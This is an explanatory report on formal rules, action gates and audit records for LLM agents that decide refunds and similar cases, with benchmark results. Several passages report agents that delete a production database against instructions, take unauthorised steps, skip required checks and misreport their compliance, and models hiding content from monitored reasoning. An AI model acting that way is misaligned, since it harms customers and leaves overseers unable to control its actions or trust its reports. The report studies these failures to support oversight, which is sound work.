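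The default is hard to beat because these appeals contain little decisive evidence and most succeed. An LLM told to approve unless it found clear grounds for rejection might have done better. Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally, whereas a comment in the company's code describes approvals as irreversible and rejections as open to review. A company more concerned with avoiding irreversible mistakes might accept some wrongful rejections to catch more bad appeals, though three wrongful rejections for every bad appeal caught is a lot.

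*Hybrid AI Patterns* suggests sending undecided cases to a person, with the LLM's view attached as a note, but reports no measurements. The program's confidence would be a poor guide to which cases need a person, because on the 139 held-out appeals the program reported high confidence for 70% of its correct decisions and 64% of its wrong ones.

### How engines compare with frontier models

No published experiment appears to compare a rule engine with a late-2026 frontier model, such as GPT-6 Astra, on the same rules and facts. The closest evidence comes from older models.

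*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) compared a rule engine with LLMs on rules with nested exceptions, in which a requirement applies unless an exception does, and a further condition can cancel the exception. The engine and GPT-5.4 both decided all 20 difficult insurance cases correctly, while three other configurations of frontier LLMs each failed the same case. The researchers' company, Aethis, makes the engine, and the engine's perfect score was guaranteed because its own rules define the right answers. On 949 cases from LegalBench, an independent set of legal tasks, the engine was significantly more accurate than each of three frontier models. GPT-5.4 was less accurate there partly because it was sensitive to the format of the prompt.

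An older study of tax calculations produced contradictory results. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, had LLMs either calculate the tax directly or translate the law and the facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, for software to solve. These are the results for 100 cases:

| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
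|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| o3 | Direct | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 | Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 |

The rule engine helped o3 but lowered GPT-5's accuracy. In this experiment, the LLM rewrote the rules for every case, whereas a shop would keep one tested table. The engine solves every case when people write both the rules and the facts in Prolog, so the errors came from the LLMs' translation into Prolog.

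A missing answer can be better than a wrong one, because a taxpayer whose program fails to run can go to a professional, while a wrong return may lead to a penalty. Jurayj and colleagues estimate that GPT-5's errors and refusals cost an average of $123 per case with Prolog and $299 without it, although the second estimate is very uncertain.

A rule engine may still help newer models with complicated cases. In *RuleTrek* (2026), 11 frontier LLMs applied rules that the researchers had already selected and verified, and the best of them, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored only 60.4%. Part of the difficulty was gathering facts scattered across each scenario, and an engine would need those facts too.

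A rule engine's rules also stay the same when an LLM changes. In March 2026, Simpson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 spacecraft certification cases wrong. They ran those seven cases ten more times each, and all 70 answers were wrong. A prompt meant to fix this reduced the wrongful refusals from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals. By April, with the original prompt and the same model name, Opus made one error. The change happened to be an improvement, but a company relying on its March test would have missed it.

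A rule engine protects the rules, but not the inputs, from such changes. If the LLM that reads customers' messages changes in the same way, the shop's decisions can change even though its refund table stays the same. The shop therefore needs to regularly rerun a set of messages whose correct values are known through the LLM, even when nobody has edited the rules.

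## Checking an agent's actions against formal rules

A rule engine controls refunds only if the shop's software sends every case through it. Many shops instead give an agent tools, such as "look up order" and "pay refund", and let it choose which to use and when. An action gate still lets the agent choose, but checks each tool call before it runs.

### How a gate works

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes a design that security engineers have long used. An enforcement point intercepts the agent's call. A decision point, often called a policy engine, checks the call against rules from a separate store and decides whether to allow it. The enforcement point then runs or refuses the call.

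Two languages for such rules are Cedar, which Amazon Web Services released as open source, and Rego, which belongs to an engine called Open Policy Agent. In Cedar, the shop's rule for full refunds could look like this:

```cedar
permit(principal, action == Action::"pay_full_refund", resource)
when {
  context.days_since_purchase <= 14 ||
  (context.days_since_purchase <= 30 && context.item_opened == false)
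};
```

The principal is the agent, the resource is the order, and the context holds the facts of the case. The symbol `||` means "or" and `&&` means "and". Cedar denies any call that no rule permits.

If the agent proposes a full refund for the opened headphones on day 20, the first condition fails because 20 is more than 14, and the second fails because the box is open. The gate blocks the call and returns a reason the shop wrote, such as "opened items get store credit on days 15 to 30". The shop needs a separate rule for store credit.

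If nobody recorded whether the box was open, Cedar cannot evaluate the second condition, so the permission does not apply and the payment stops. The shop could instead permit everything and add prohibitions for the exceptions, but Cedar skips a prohibition it cannot evaluate, so the same missing fact would let the payment through. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) present *NOMOS*, a system that turns written policies into gates. When a policy requires confirmation or authorisation, they prefer rules that block a call until a condition holds. Their gate also takes facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so the agent cannot get a payment through by stating that the customer agreed to it.

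### What a gate cannot do

A gate on payments cannot correct a wrongful refusal or a false promise, and it cannot make the agent recover after a blocked call. In one airline task in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), the agent kept making calls that the same gate blocked, and it failed all five attempts.

Overall, though, their gates helped. The researchers wrote four for the τ²-bench airline tasks, where the tools carry out any well-formed request even if the airline's policy forbids it. Without gates, 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures left the database wrong without producing an error message. The gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test.

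Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's gain came from the gate that checks whether a booking qualifies for cancellation. In an audit, all 161 of that gate's refusals were correct. The baggage gate refused 42 calls, and 40 of those refusals were wrong. Gates brought no improvement on retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden requests.

### How much of a policy code can enforce

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, went through the policies of three agent benchmarks and judged which requirements software could enforce:

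| Benchmark | Agent's job | Enforceable requirements |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Airline customer service | 42 of 51 |
| CAR-bench | In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 |

That makes 93 of 126, or 74%. All but five of the 93 need only simple checks, such as comparing the customer's ID with the ticket owner's. The other 33 requirements concern the agent's tone, unsupported statements, the order of steps, or common sense. Under one airline rule, for example, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and someone has to judge what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that code could enforce. It blocks compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", which few customers entitled to it would do.

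The 74% is probably too high for ordinary company policies, especially those with vague terms, such as a returns policy that requires "reasonable condition." Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety, and only seven stated requirements precisely enough to verify. Two of the three policies in the table come from those seven. MedAgentBench had no such policy, so the researchers had LLMs write one with 88 rules, 50 of which came from a prompt that asked for verifiable rules.

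They then ran agents with and without gates, keeping the full policy in the prompt both times:

| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, no gate | Task success, no gate | Task success, gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the gate, the share of runs that broke a rule was zero in every row, because the researchers counted only violations of rules that the gate enforces. For MedAgentBench, the gate enforced 23 of the 34 enforceable rules. Ten of the other 11 needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Gates also prevented violations of the enforced rules when users tried to manipulate the agent.

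The success rates are more informative. They rose significantly on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench, while the airline gains could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues think a refusal with a reason helps the agent find a permitted way to finish the task. Some of the gated tools also required extra information, such as the customer's ID for a cancellation, and collecting it may also have helped. But the CAR-bench tools required no extra information and success still rose by 13 points, so the refusals themselves seem to have been useful.

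### A gate that blocked 85 of 86 runs

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro translate the same 88-rule medical policy into Cedar. Claude Opus 4.7 added rules from the code of Hong and colleagues' gate. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs through the Cedar rules. Of the 300 ordinary runs made with the earlier gate in place, 86 contained an attempt to write to a patient's record, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of them.

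Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rate to their rules enforcing more of the policy than the earlier 23 did. But a gate that refused every write would have blocked all 86, and they did not measure whether an agent could still do its job.

The published rules and counts support both readings. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate who the patient is and get the user's confirmation before writing. An agent that skipped this step broke the policy, which also requires it. However, both rules test the same true-or-false value, so they are one check counted twice. According to comments in the code, that value is true only if the agent has restated the patient's record number and date of birth, although the policy also accepts a name and date of birth.

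Other rules are plainly stricter than the policy:

- One rule refuses any order for a medical service whose stated priority is not "stat", meaning immediate. Another refuses "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. A routine order can pass both only if the agent leaves the priority out. The first of these rules fired 280 times, and a comment beside it notes that it cannot be derived from the policy.
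- The policy allows a duplicate entry if the user confirms that it is intended. The Cedar rule refuses all duplicates.
- After a tool error, the policy tells the agent to stop, report the failure and propose safe next steps. The Cedar rule refuses every call while the last result is an error, including a lookup that might resolve the problem.

A replay also counts a whole run as blocked after a single refusal. A live agent could have asked for the missing confirmation and tried again, so the 85 blocked runs are not necessarily 85 failed tasks. The result shows that the gate is strict. The gate probably blocks some actions correctly and others unnecessarily, but the result doesn't show the proportion.

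In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi test each rule by replaying it over runs in which an agent without a gate completed its task, and counting how many calls the rule would have refused. One telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the LLM that translated the policy turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The test exposed the mistake before the gate went live, because the ban would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

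For the medical rules, a person would also have to read some of the runs, because MedAgentBench can count a task as successful even if the agent never asked for confirmation.

Live results can also reveal over-blocking. Yu, Kim and Choi tested an agent on the τ²-bench airline tasks with and without a gate. Without the gate, the agent made 353 calls that changed data, and 234 of them broke the policy. With it, the agent made 116 such calls, and 3 broke the policy. The number of permissible calls therefore fell only slightly, from 119 to 113.

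### Asking a second model

Cedar evaluates one request at a time and keeps no record of the conversation. If a rule depends on whether the customer agreed to a booking after hearing all the details, other software has to work that out and supply the answer as a fact. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) found in *PolicyGuard* that 29 of 43 airline requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups.

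Their system, which is unrelated to the message filter of the same name, replaces the policy engine with a second LLM. Before each tool call that would change data, this LLM reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for that tool. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either allows the call or blocks it and suggests what to do, such as offering travel insurance before booking.

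Kang and colleagues compared it with ToolGuard, a gate made of generated code that could not see the conversation in this test. The table shows how many airline tasks each agent completed in all four attempts. The agent should refuse a request in 24 tasks and carry one out in 26.

| Agent | Gate | Refusal tasks (of 24) | Action tasks (of 26) | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 18 | 5 | 46% |
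| GPT-5.4 | ToolGuard | 21 | 5 | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 5 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 24 | 5 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 15 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 19 | 3 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 24 | 6 | 60% |

PolicyGuard raised pass^4 by 6 to 12 points. The evidence for a gain is stronger for the three agents together than for each one alone. Together, they passed 15 more tasks with PolicyGuard, 13 of which were refusals. Like a gate in code, a second model that checks actions rarely gets the agent to do what the customer is entitled to, and it doesn't check spoken promises.

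ToolGuard's over-blocking reduced the number of action tasks that Sonnet completed reliably from 13 to 5. It refused 71% to 79% of data-changing calls, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard. The gates that Hong and colleagues wrote by hand did not reduce success on the airline tasks, so the problem is probably ToolGuard's rules and its lack of access to the conversation, rather than code gates in general.

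The second model needs to be separate from the agent. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, pass^4 rose by only 4 points instead of 12. The separate check takes time, however. Yu, Kim and Choi found that their own version of PolicyGuard made conversations 74% longer on average, while their code gate decides in microseconds. PolicyGuard's verdicts can also vary between runs, unlike Cedar's.

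### Guiding the whole procedure

A check at the final action can come too late. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, an agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to change on their phone, and confirm that the fix worked. The customer makes many of the changes, so there may be no tool call for a gate to check. By the researchers' count, 54% of the telecom requirements concern the order of steps, compared with about 4% or 5% in airline and retail.

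Kang, Yu and Hwang's *PolicyGuide* (August 2026) turns each policy into a workflow graph, a formal map of steps and branches. After every customer message, a second LLM identifies how far each request has progressed and gives the agent the next step. Software stores that position between messages. With GPT-5.4 as both the agent and the second LLM, mean pass^4 across the three domains rose from 42% to 62%. Most of the gain came from telecom, which rose from 19% to 61%. Airline rose from 46% to 62%, and retail hardly changed.

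Here the action tasks did improve. GPT-5.4 reliably completed 4% of those in telecom by itself, 3% with PolicyGuard and 55% with PolicyGuide.

A further comparison separates the formal workflow from the help in following it. These are pass^4 scores, with a smaller set of tasks for retail and telecom:

| Set-up | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
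| Agent with the workflow graph in its prompt | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Second model guiding from the prose policy | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Second model guiding from the workflow graph | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

The graph helped little when an agent had to follow it unaided, and in retail it made the agent perform worse. It helped a great deal when a second model used it and software tracked the current position in the graph. The prose version of the guide could not store that position, so the difference between the last two rows reflects the tracking as well as the notation.

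PolicyGuide guides more than it enforces. It removes the first unauthorised data-changing call after each customer message and explains what is missing. It then lets further calls through until the customer's next message, so an agent that immediately repeats the forbidden call will succeed.

### When to enforce and when to guide

Baracaldo calls rules in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the LLM may not comply. One coding agent deleted a production database after being clearly told to change nothing. Proper access controls could have prevented the deletion. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) makes the same argument about procedures. An LLM follows a written instruction with some probability, whereas a program takes an "if" branch exactly when its condition holds.

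Baracaldo accepts rules in the prompt because they help the agent plan, but warns against relying on them where software could enforce the rule. Precise rules should go into code, while vague ones, such as a rule against flattering users, need a model's judgement. A shop following this advice would enforce the 14-day refund limit with a gate and rely on the prompt for politeness. It would also state the limit in the prompt so that the agent does not promise a refund that the gate will block.

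Critics of hard enforcement point out that the steps of a task can often be done in several valid orders, and a gate that accepts only one will block good work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, describes enforced workflows as trading flexibility for reliability. In *AgentLTL* (2026), stopping runs at the first procedural violation cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 50–62% to 25–38%, depending on task difficulty. Those agents had no chance to recover, so the result is a strong argument against ending the run but a weaker one against refusing a single call and giving the agent a reason, which did not lower success in Hong and colleagues' tests.

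Many problems with the sequence of steps also disappear if the rule describes what must be true when the agent acts. A refund agent can look up the order before or after asking about the box. The Cedar rule for full refunds accepts either sequence because it tests only the facts available when the agent proposes the payment.

Some procedures depend on order, such as diagnosing a phone fault before changing settings. In *One Step at a Time* (2026), software chooses the order and gives the model one step at a time. The model then cannot skip ahead, but it has to work well while seeing only part of the procedure, which the weaker models in the bank experiment could not do.

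## What a decision record can show an auditor

Suppose the customer with the headphones got store credit, and three months later she complains that the shop owed her a full refund. Whoever handles the complaint has only the shop's records to go on. People often call such records "traceable" or "auditable" without separating four properties:

- Logging records what happened. A message arrived, the agent looked up an order, and the shop issued store credit.
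- Traceability connects an outcome to the inputs and rules that led to it.
- Explanation gives reasons that a person can follow, such as "opened items get store credit after day 14".
- Auditability lets an outsider check whether the shop followed its policy and work out who was responsible if it didn't.

A shop can have some of these without the others. It may log every message and tool call but not the version of the policy in the prompt. It may also send each customer a clear explanation that nobody can connect to the rules. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that developers have to build auditability in from the start, because an auditor cannot recover evidence that the system never captured.

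### One refund, four records

Suppose the customer gets store credit under all four arrangements, and the shop keeps everything its software produces. The decision traces would look roughly like this:

| | Free-form prompt | Specification in the prompt | Engine execution | Action gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Prompt, version 12 | Refund table, version 7, inside the prompt | Refund table, version 7 | Prompt, version 12; gate rules, version 4 |
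| Facts | Her message, order record | Her message, order record | Days = 20; opened = true, with the words she used | Days = 20; opened = true |
| Rule | None | "Row 3", written by the LLM | Row 3, written by the engine | No rule permits a full refund; one permits store credit |
| Outcome | Store credit | Store credit | Store credit | Full refund blocked, then store credit issued |
| Reason | LLM's explanation | LLM's explanation | The conditions in row 3 | Shop's reason for the block; LLM's explanation |

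An auditor can get different answers from each:

| Can the auditor tell... | Free-form prompt | Specification in the prompt | Engine execution | Action gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| which rule produced the outcome? | No | No, only which row the LLM cited | Yes | Only which rule allowed or blocked each action |
| which version applied? | If the shop saved the prompt | If the shop saved the prompt | If the shop saved the table | If the shop saved the prompt and the gate's rules |
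| whether the inputs were true? | No | No | No | No |
| whether a replay would match? | No | No | Yes, from the stored values | Yes for the gate, no for the agent |

Whether a decision record identifies the policy version used depends more on good record-keeping than on notation, because an organization can number and date a prose policy as easily as a decision table.

Under any arrangement, the decision record alone cannot establish that the inputs were true. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a trace as faithful to the inputs the system received, which may differ from those it should have received. Typed inputs still help because, if the customer can prove that the box was sealed, the auditor can find the incorrect field, correct it and run the table again to see what the customer should have received.

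An auditor can replay the engine's decision only from the stored values, because the LLM may interpret the same message differently the second time. Replaying a decision made entirely by an LLM is even harder, because the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model.

### The argument that formal rules make audits easier

The case for formal specifications rests on four premises:

1. The specification gives a definite outcome for every case.
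2. The record contains the facts and the rule version needed to work out that outcome.
3. The recorded facts are true.
4. The recorded rule produced the outcome.

If all four premises hold, an auditor can check a decision by looking up one row and trust that the row explains how the decision was made. The refund table meets the first premise, but the loan table in the course study did not, because the answer depended on which software read it.

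Even if nobody knows what produced the outcome, an auditor still gets much of the benefit by running the refund table on the recorded facts and comparing the result with what the customer received. This works for decisions that an LLM made from prose, as long as someone has recorded the number of days and the state of the box as typed values. A shop could therefore let an LLM decide and have a rule engine recheck every decision overnight.

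Such a check establishes that the policy supports the outcome, but not that the policy caused it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent records, similarly distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that influence it. For example, a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it.

The cause of a decision matters because it can also affect the next customer. An LLM might give a customer store credit because the customer was rude. If the return is an opened box on day 20, store credit complies with the policy anyway. But if the LLM treated another rude customer the same way on day 10, that customer would be wrongly denied a full refund, and the shop could not have predicted this from the earlier record.

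### What the record has to contain

Nian and colleagues set out five conditions for a sound audit. Applied to a refund agent, they are:

- Action recoverability: the record includes each relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry that reads "order lookup" without the order number or the result is not enough.
- Lifecycle coverage: the record includes retries, blocked attempts and approvals. An auditor who sees only the store credit cannot tell that the agent first tried to pay a full refund.
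- Policy checkability: the record contains every field needed to decide whether the agent complied.
- Responsibility attribution: the auditor can follow the chain from the customer's request through any agents, tools and approvals to the outcome.
- Evidence integrity: the auditor has grounds to believe that nobody has altered the record.

Nian and colleagues give every policy check three possible results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. Suppose the shop requires a supervisor's approval for refunds over $200, but its log has no field for approvals. An auditor cannot tell whether any of those refunds complied, however many entries the log has. A formal rule makes this gap easier to spot before anyone runs it, because its columns list the fields the log must contain. A prose rule needs the same fields, but someone has to read it closely to find them.

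Nian and colleagues define four levels of integrity for decision records. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. An append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. In a hash-chained log, each entry carries a code computed from the previous one, so changing an entry breaks the links after it. Digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without trusting the system that produced it. A rule engine does not provide the higher levels automatically. Solozobov rates deterministic rules as supplying five of six kinds of evidence by design; the sixth, timing and ordering data, needs separate tamper-evident logging.

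Keeping good records need not add much delay. Aegis is software that checks tool calls before they run and writes signed, hash-chained records. Nian and colleagues report that in tests it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while an LLM typically takes at least a second to respond. Reconstructing events after the logs are gone is much less useful. One method hides statistical signals in the text that each agent generates, which can show an auditor which agent wrote which part, but not whether the agents followed a policy.

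### What common trace formats leave out

Developers rarely design an agent's log from nothing. They mostly use the trace format that comes with their software. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, ran a reconstruction program on one example from each of six formats, including those for Amazon's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's agent tools. It looked for seven kinds of information:

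| Information | Fully recoverable | Partly recoverable | Not recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Who operated the agent | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| What the agent had authority to do | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy behind the action | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| State of the system afterwards | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Model's reasoning | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The action was the only item that all six examples fully preserved. Three had no record of the policy behind the action, which is the item an auditor most needs when reviewing a refund.

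These counts describe six examples written to demonstrate the program, so they are not failure rates for real systems. Only Solozobov classified the examples. A developer can often fill a gap, for instance by writing the policy version into every log entry. The zero for reasoning follows partly from the method, which classifies a model's internal deliberation as "opaque" in every format, so it is not the result of six independent tests.

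In a comparison of system types, Solozobov similarly rates the decision logic of rule engines as available, because the rules themselves are the logic, and the logic of agents built on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as LLMs) as opaque. These ratings are one researcher's analytical judgements. They cover systems in which several agents delegate work to one another and exclude simpler single agents like the one in the refund example.

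The ratings for trained classifiers are higher than a reader might expect. Their logic counts as available because the developer can store the parameters and reproduce the output exactly. By that standard, an LLM that a shop runs on its own computers with fixed settings might also qualify, even though nobody could read its rules. A rule engine lets an auditor understand a decision as well as reproduce it.

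A decision engine that gets its inputs from an LLM resembles Solozobov's "hybrid" category, in which trained models feed scores to rules. Hybrids supply three of the six kinds of evidence by design, compared with five for rules alone. Their weak point is the handover from model to rules. In Solozobov's example, a payment gets a fraud score of 0.72 and passes because the threshold for review is 0.75. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the investigator needs the score, the threshold and the context behind both. For a refund, the equivalent evidence is the value "opened = true", the customer's words, and the version of the LLM that derived the value from those words.

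### When a model cites row 3

When an engine executes the decision table, the recorded rule produces the outcome. In this case, the engine found that row 3 matched and returned the contents of that row's outcome cell. If someone had changed that cell to "refusal", the customer would have received a refusal.

An LLM that reads the same table and writes "store credit, under row 3" generates both the outcome and the citation as text. It may have applied row 3, or it may have produced store credit for some other reason and then cited a row that matched it. The record looks the same either way, so when the specification is in the prompt, an auditor cannot assume that the recorded rule produced the outcome.

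Self-reported rationales can even misstate what an agent did. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests whether agents follow long policy documents while they work. Some agents skipped a required check and carried on as if it had passed, while others made the check and then acted against its result. Their reports could still be detailed and well organised. One Gemini agent described its "strict" compliance case by case, but the description was wrong. A GPT-5.5 agent took unauthorised steps to remove departing employees and reported those steps as required actions completed on time.

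Text that a model writes before it answers could be better evidence than an explanation it writes afterwards, because the model may use that text to reach its answer. This looked promising in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning, which made it harder for them to hide anything there.

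The newer evidence is less encouraging. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

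Two of the institute's findings bear on rationales. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

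Deciding a refund takes far less thought than solving a competition problem, so a current model can choose a row without writing out any reasoning. Astra did this for most of its decisions in StreamDecisionBench. An auditor of those decisions would have had no reasoning to read, and any explanation would have come after the decision.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the trend will continue. Better pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, makes the model better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can give it more control over the reasoning it does write.

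None of these studies measured how often a rationale for a routine decision is false. In the tests of omission, the model was explicitly told to leave something out, an instruction a shop would have no reason to give. The tests show that a model can reach an answer without writing down how, so an auditor cannot take the rationale as a full account, though many rationales may still be accurate.

A shop can test whether an LLM's answers depend on the facts cited in its rationales by changing those facts. If the rationale for giving store credit is that the box was open, the shop can submit the same case with a sealed box, and the answer should change to a full refund. The shop can then change something the rationale does not mention, such as the customer's tone or the order of the rows in a table with the Unique hit policy, and the answer should stay the same. Repeating this over many cases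 would measure how much the model's answers depend on the facts it cites, but it could not prove what happened in one past decision.

### Right outcomes without the checks

Comparing outcomes with the table also misses agents that were right by luck. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks to cancel a flight and says she booked it that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. An agent that cancels without checking the booking time gets the right result if she is honest, but it would also cancel for a customer who was lying.

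Their method for finding these cases depends on having the policy as code:

1. Software finds each call in the log that changed data, such as a cancellation.
2. It runs the code for the rules that govern that call.
3. Whenever the code looks up a fact, such as the booking time, the software searches the earlier log for the same lookup or another that would have supplied the same fact.
4. If there is none, the agent acted without the information it needed, and the software flags a near miss.

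Rabinovich and colleagues applied it to six LLMs on the τ²-bench airline tasks. In 8% to 17% of runs in which the agent changed data, they found near misses that a check of outcomes alone would have passed, because the final database was correct.

Kang and colleagues used a similar measure in their study of PolicyGuide, but counted individual data-changing calls in successful runs. These are the shares that lacked at least one required lookup:

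| Set-up | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| PolicyGuard | 32.5% | 47.3% |
| PolicyGuide | 15.6% | 34.7% |

PolicyGuard, the second model that reviews each action, made agents more reliable but did not reduce near misses. Guiding the agent through the whole procedure did reduce them. The near-miss figures may be too high because some of the missing lookups may have been unnecessary. The list of required lookups came from ToolGuard's generated code, and ToolGuard also blocked many calls that it should have allowed.

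Checking every step also turns up faults that hardly matter. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that compares agents' traces with their instructions. In 449 of 723 faults reported for Claude, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions prohibited. In 11 others, it did a calculation itself when it should have used the calculator. The second fault could cost a customer money, so an auditor needs faults ranked by seriousness as well as counted.

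### A log that exposes skipped checks

The bank procedures that Yu and colleagues compiled into programs produce a log designed for this purpose. Under paging, the LLM's progress reports and tool calls for a credit card application form a log roughly like this:

```text
start     apply_credit_card
call      check_username_exist
tool      look up username -> true
return    holds: true, evidence: excerpt from the lookup
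tool      apply_credit_card -> success
complete
```

The evidence for the check's result must appear between its "call" and "return" lines. Yu and colleagues prove that this structure makes three faults detectable: a result without matching evidence, a tool call that the current step does not allow, and a final action taken before the checks have succeeded. Software can look for the cited evidence between those lines and confirm that it came from the right tool with the right arguments. If the agent had applied for the card before looking up the username, the order of the lines would show it.

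The log does not stop the agent from doing so, and Yu and colleagues still recommend hard controls for irreversible actions. A well-formed entry also does not guarantee that the LLM understood the evidence. The LLM could copy a lookup result of "false" and still report that the condition holds. An auditor can catch this by comparing the excerpt with the verdict, which is far easier than working out from a conversation whether the check took place. The proof covers what the log makes detectable, but the experiment did not measure how many such faults auditors would find.

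If a bank's model is too weak for paging, the bank could probably get most of the audit benefit by showing the model the whole program and still requiring the same reports, since the reports alone did no significant harm.

### Errors that single records do not reveal

A breach can go unnoticed even when every decision is recorded perfectly. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the whole breaks the policy. One of the four types of violation it lists is the "cumulative sum violation". Suppose the shop lets an agent refund up to $500 per customer per month without approval, and the agent refunds the same customer $200 three times in one month. Each refund is within the limit, but together they exceed it by $100. To detect this, the auditor needs records linked by customer. To prevent it, the gate needs the customer's total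 for the month as an input.

Complaints are also a poor guide to errors, because customers who are wrongly denied a refund may complain, but those who wrongly receive one rarely do. Solozobov makes the same point about fraud detection: a wrongly blocked payment leads to reviews and appeals, but a missed fraud leaves a record that looks like any legitimate payment. An auditor therefore has to sample approved refunds as well as disputed ones, and check some of the recorded facts against an outside source, such as the warehouse's inspection of the returned item.

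### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Suppliers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. People significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions can also ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Deciding an ordinary shop refund would not normally count as high-risk.

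Neither duty requires a decision table or any other formal notation. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, which for uses such as credit scoring would then start in December 2027 at the latest. Organisations should check the current legal text before relying on either date.

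### Whether auditors do better with a specification

The studies of agent records examine what the records contain but do not measure how well auditors use them. They do not show that people find more errors, or find them faster, with a decision table than with prose.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant errors in a few hundred refund decisions and give every auditor the same facts. One group would get the exact policy in plain English, another the table, and a third the table with software that recalculates each outcome. Researchers would record the errors found, the false alarms and the time taken. They could also measure agreement between auditors, since people often disagree about whether an agent complied.

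The software would probably make the largest difference, because it can check every decision while a person checks a sample. With only four rules, the table may be little better than well-written prose. If the policy itself is wrong, as with the missing exception for faulty goods, every refusal that follows it would pass the audit in all three groups.

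## Writing a specification that says what was meant

A rule engine applies the rules it is given, even if they are wrong. Suppose the author of the refund table types 13 instead of 14, so row 1 covers `[0..13]` and rows 2 and 3 cover `(13..30]`. Every customer who returns an opened item on day 14 now gets store credit instead of a full refund, and every decision record correctly lists row 3 as the rule applied. An LLM applying a prose policy might decide some of those cases correctly and others incorrectly. Using an engine therefore moves the main risk of error from applying the rules to writing them.

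### Faults that software can find in a table

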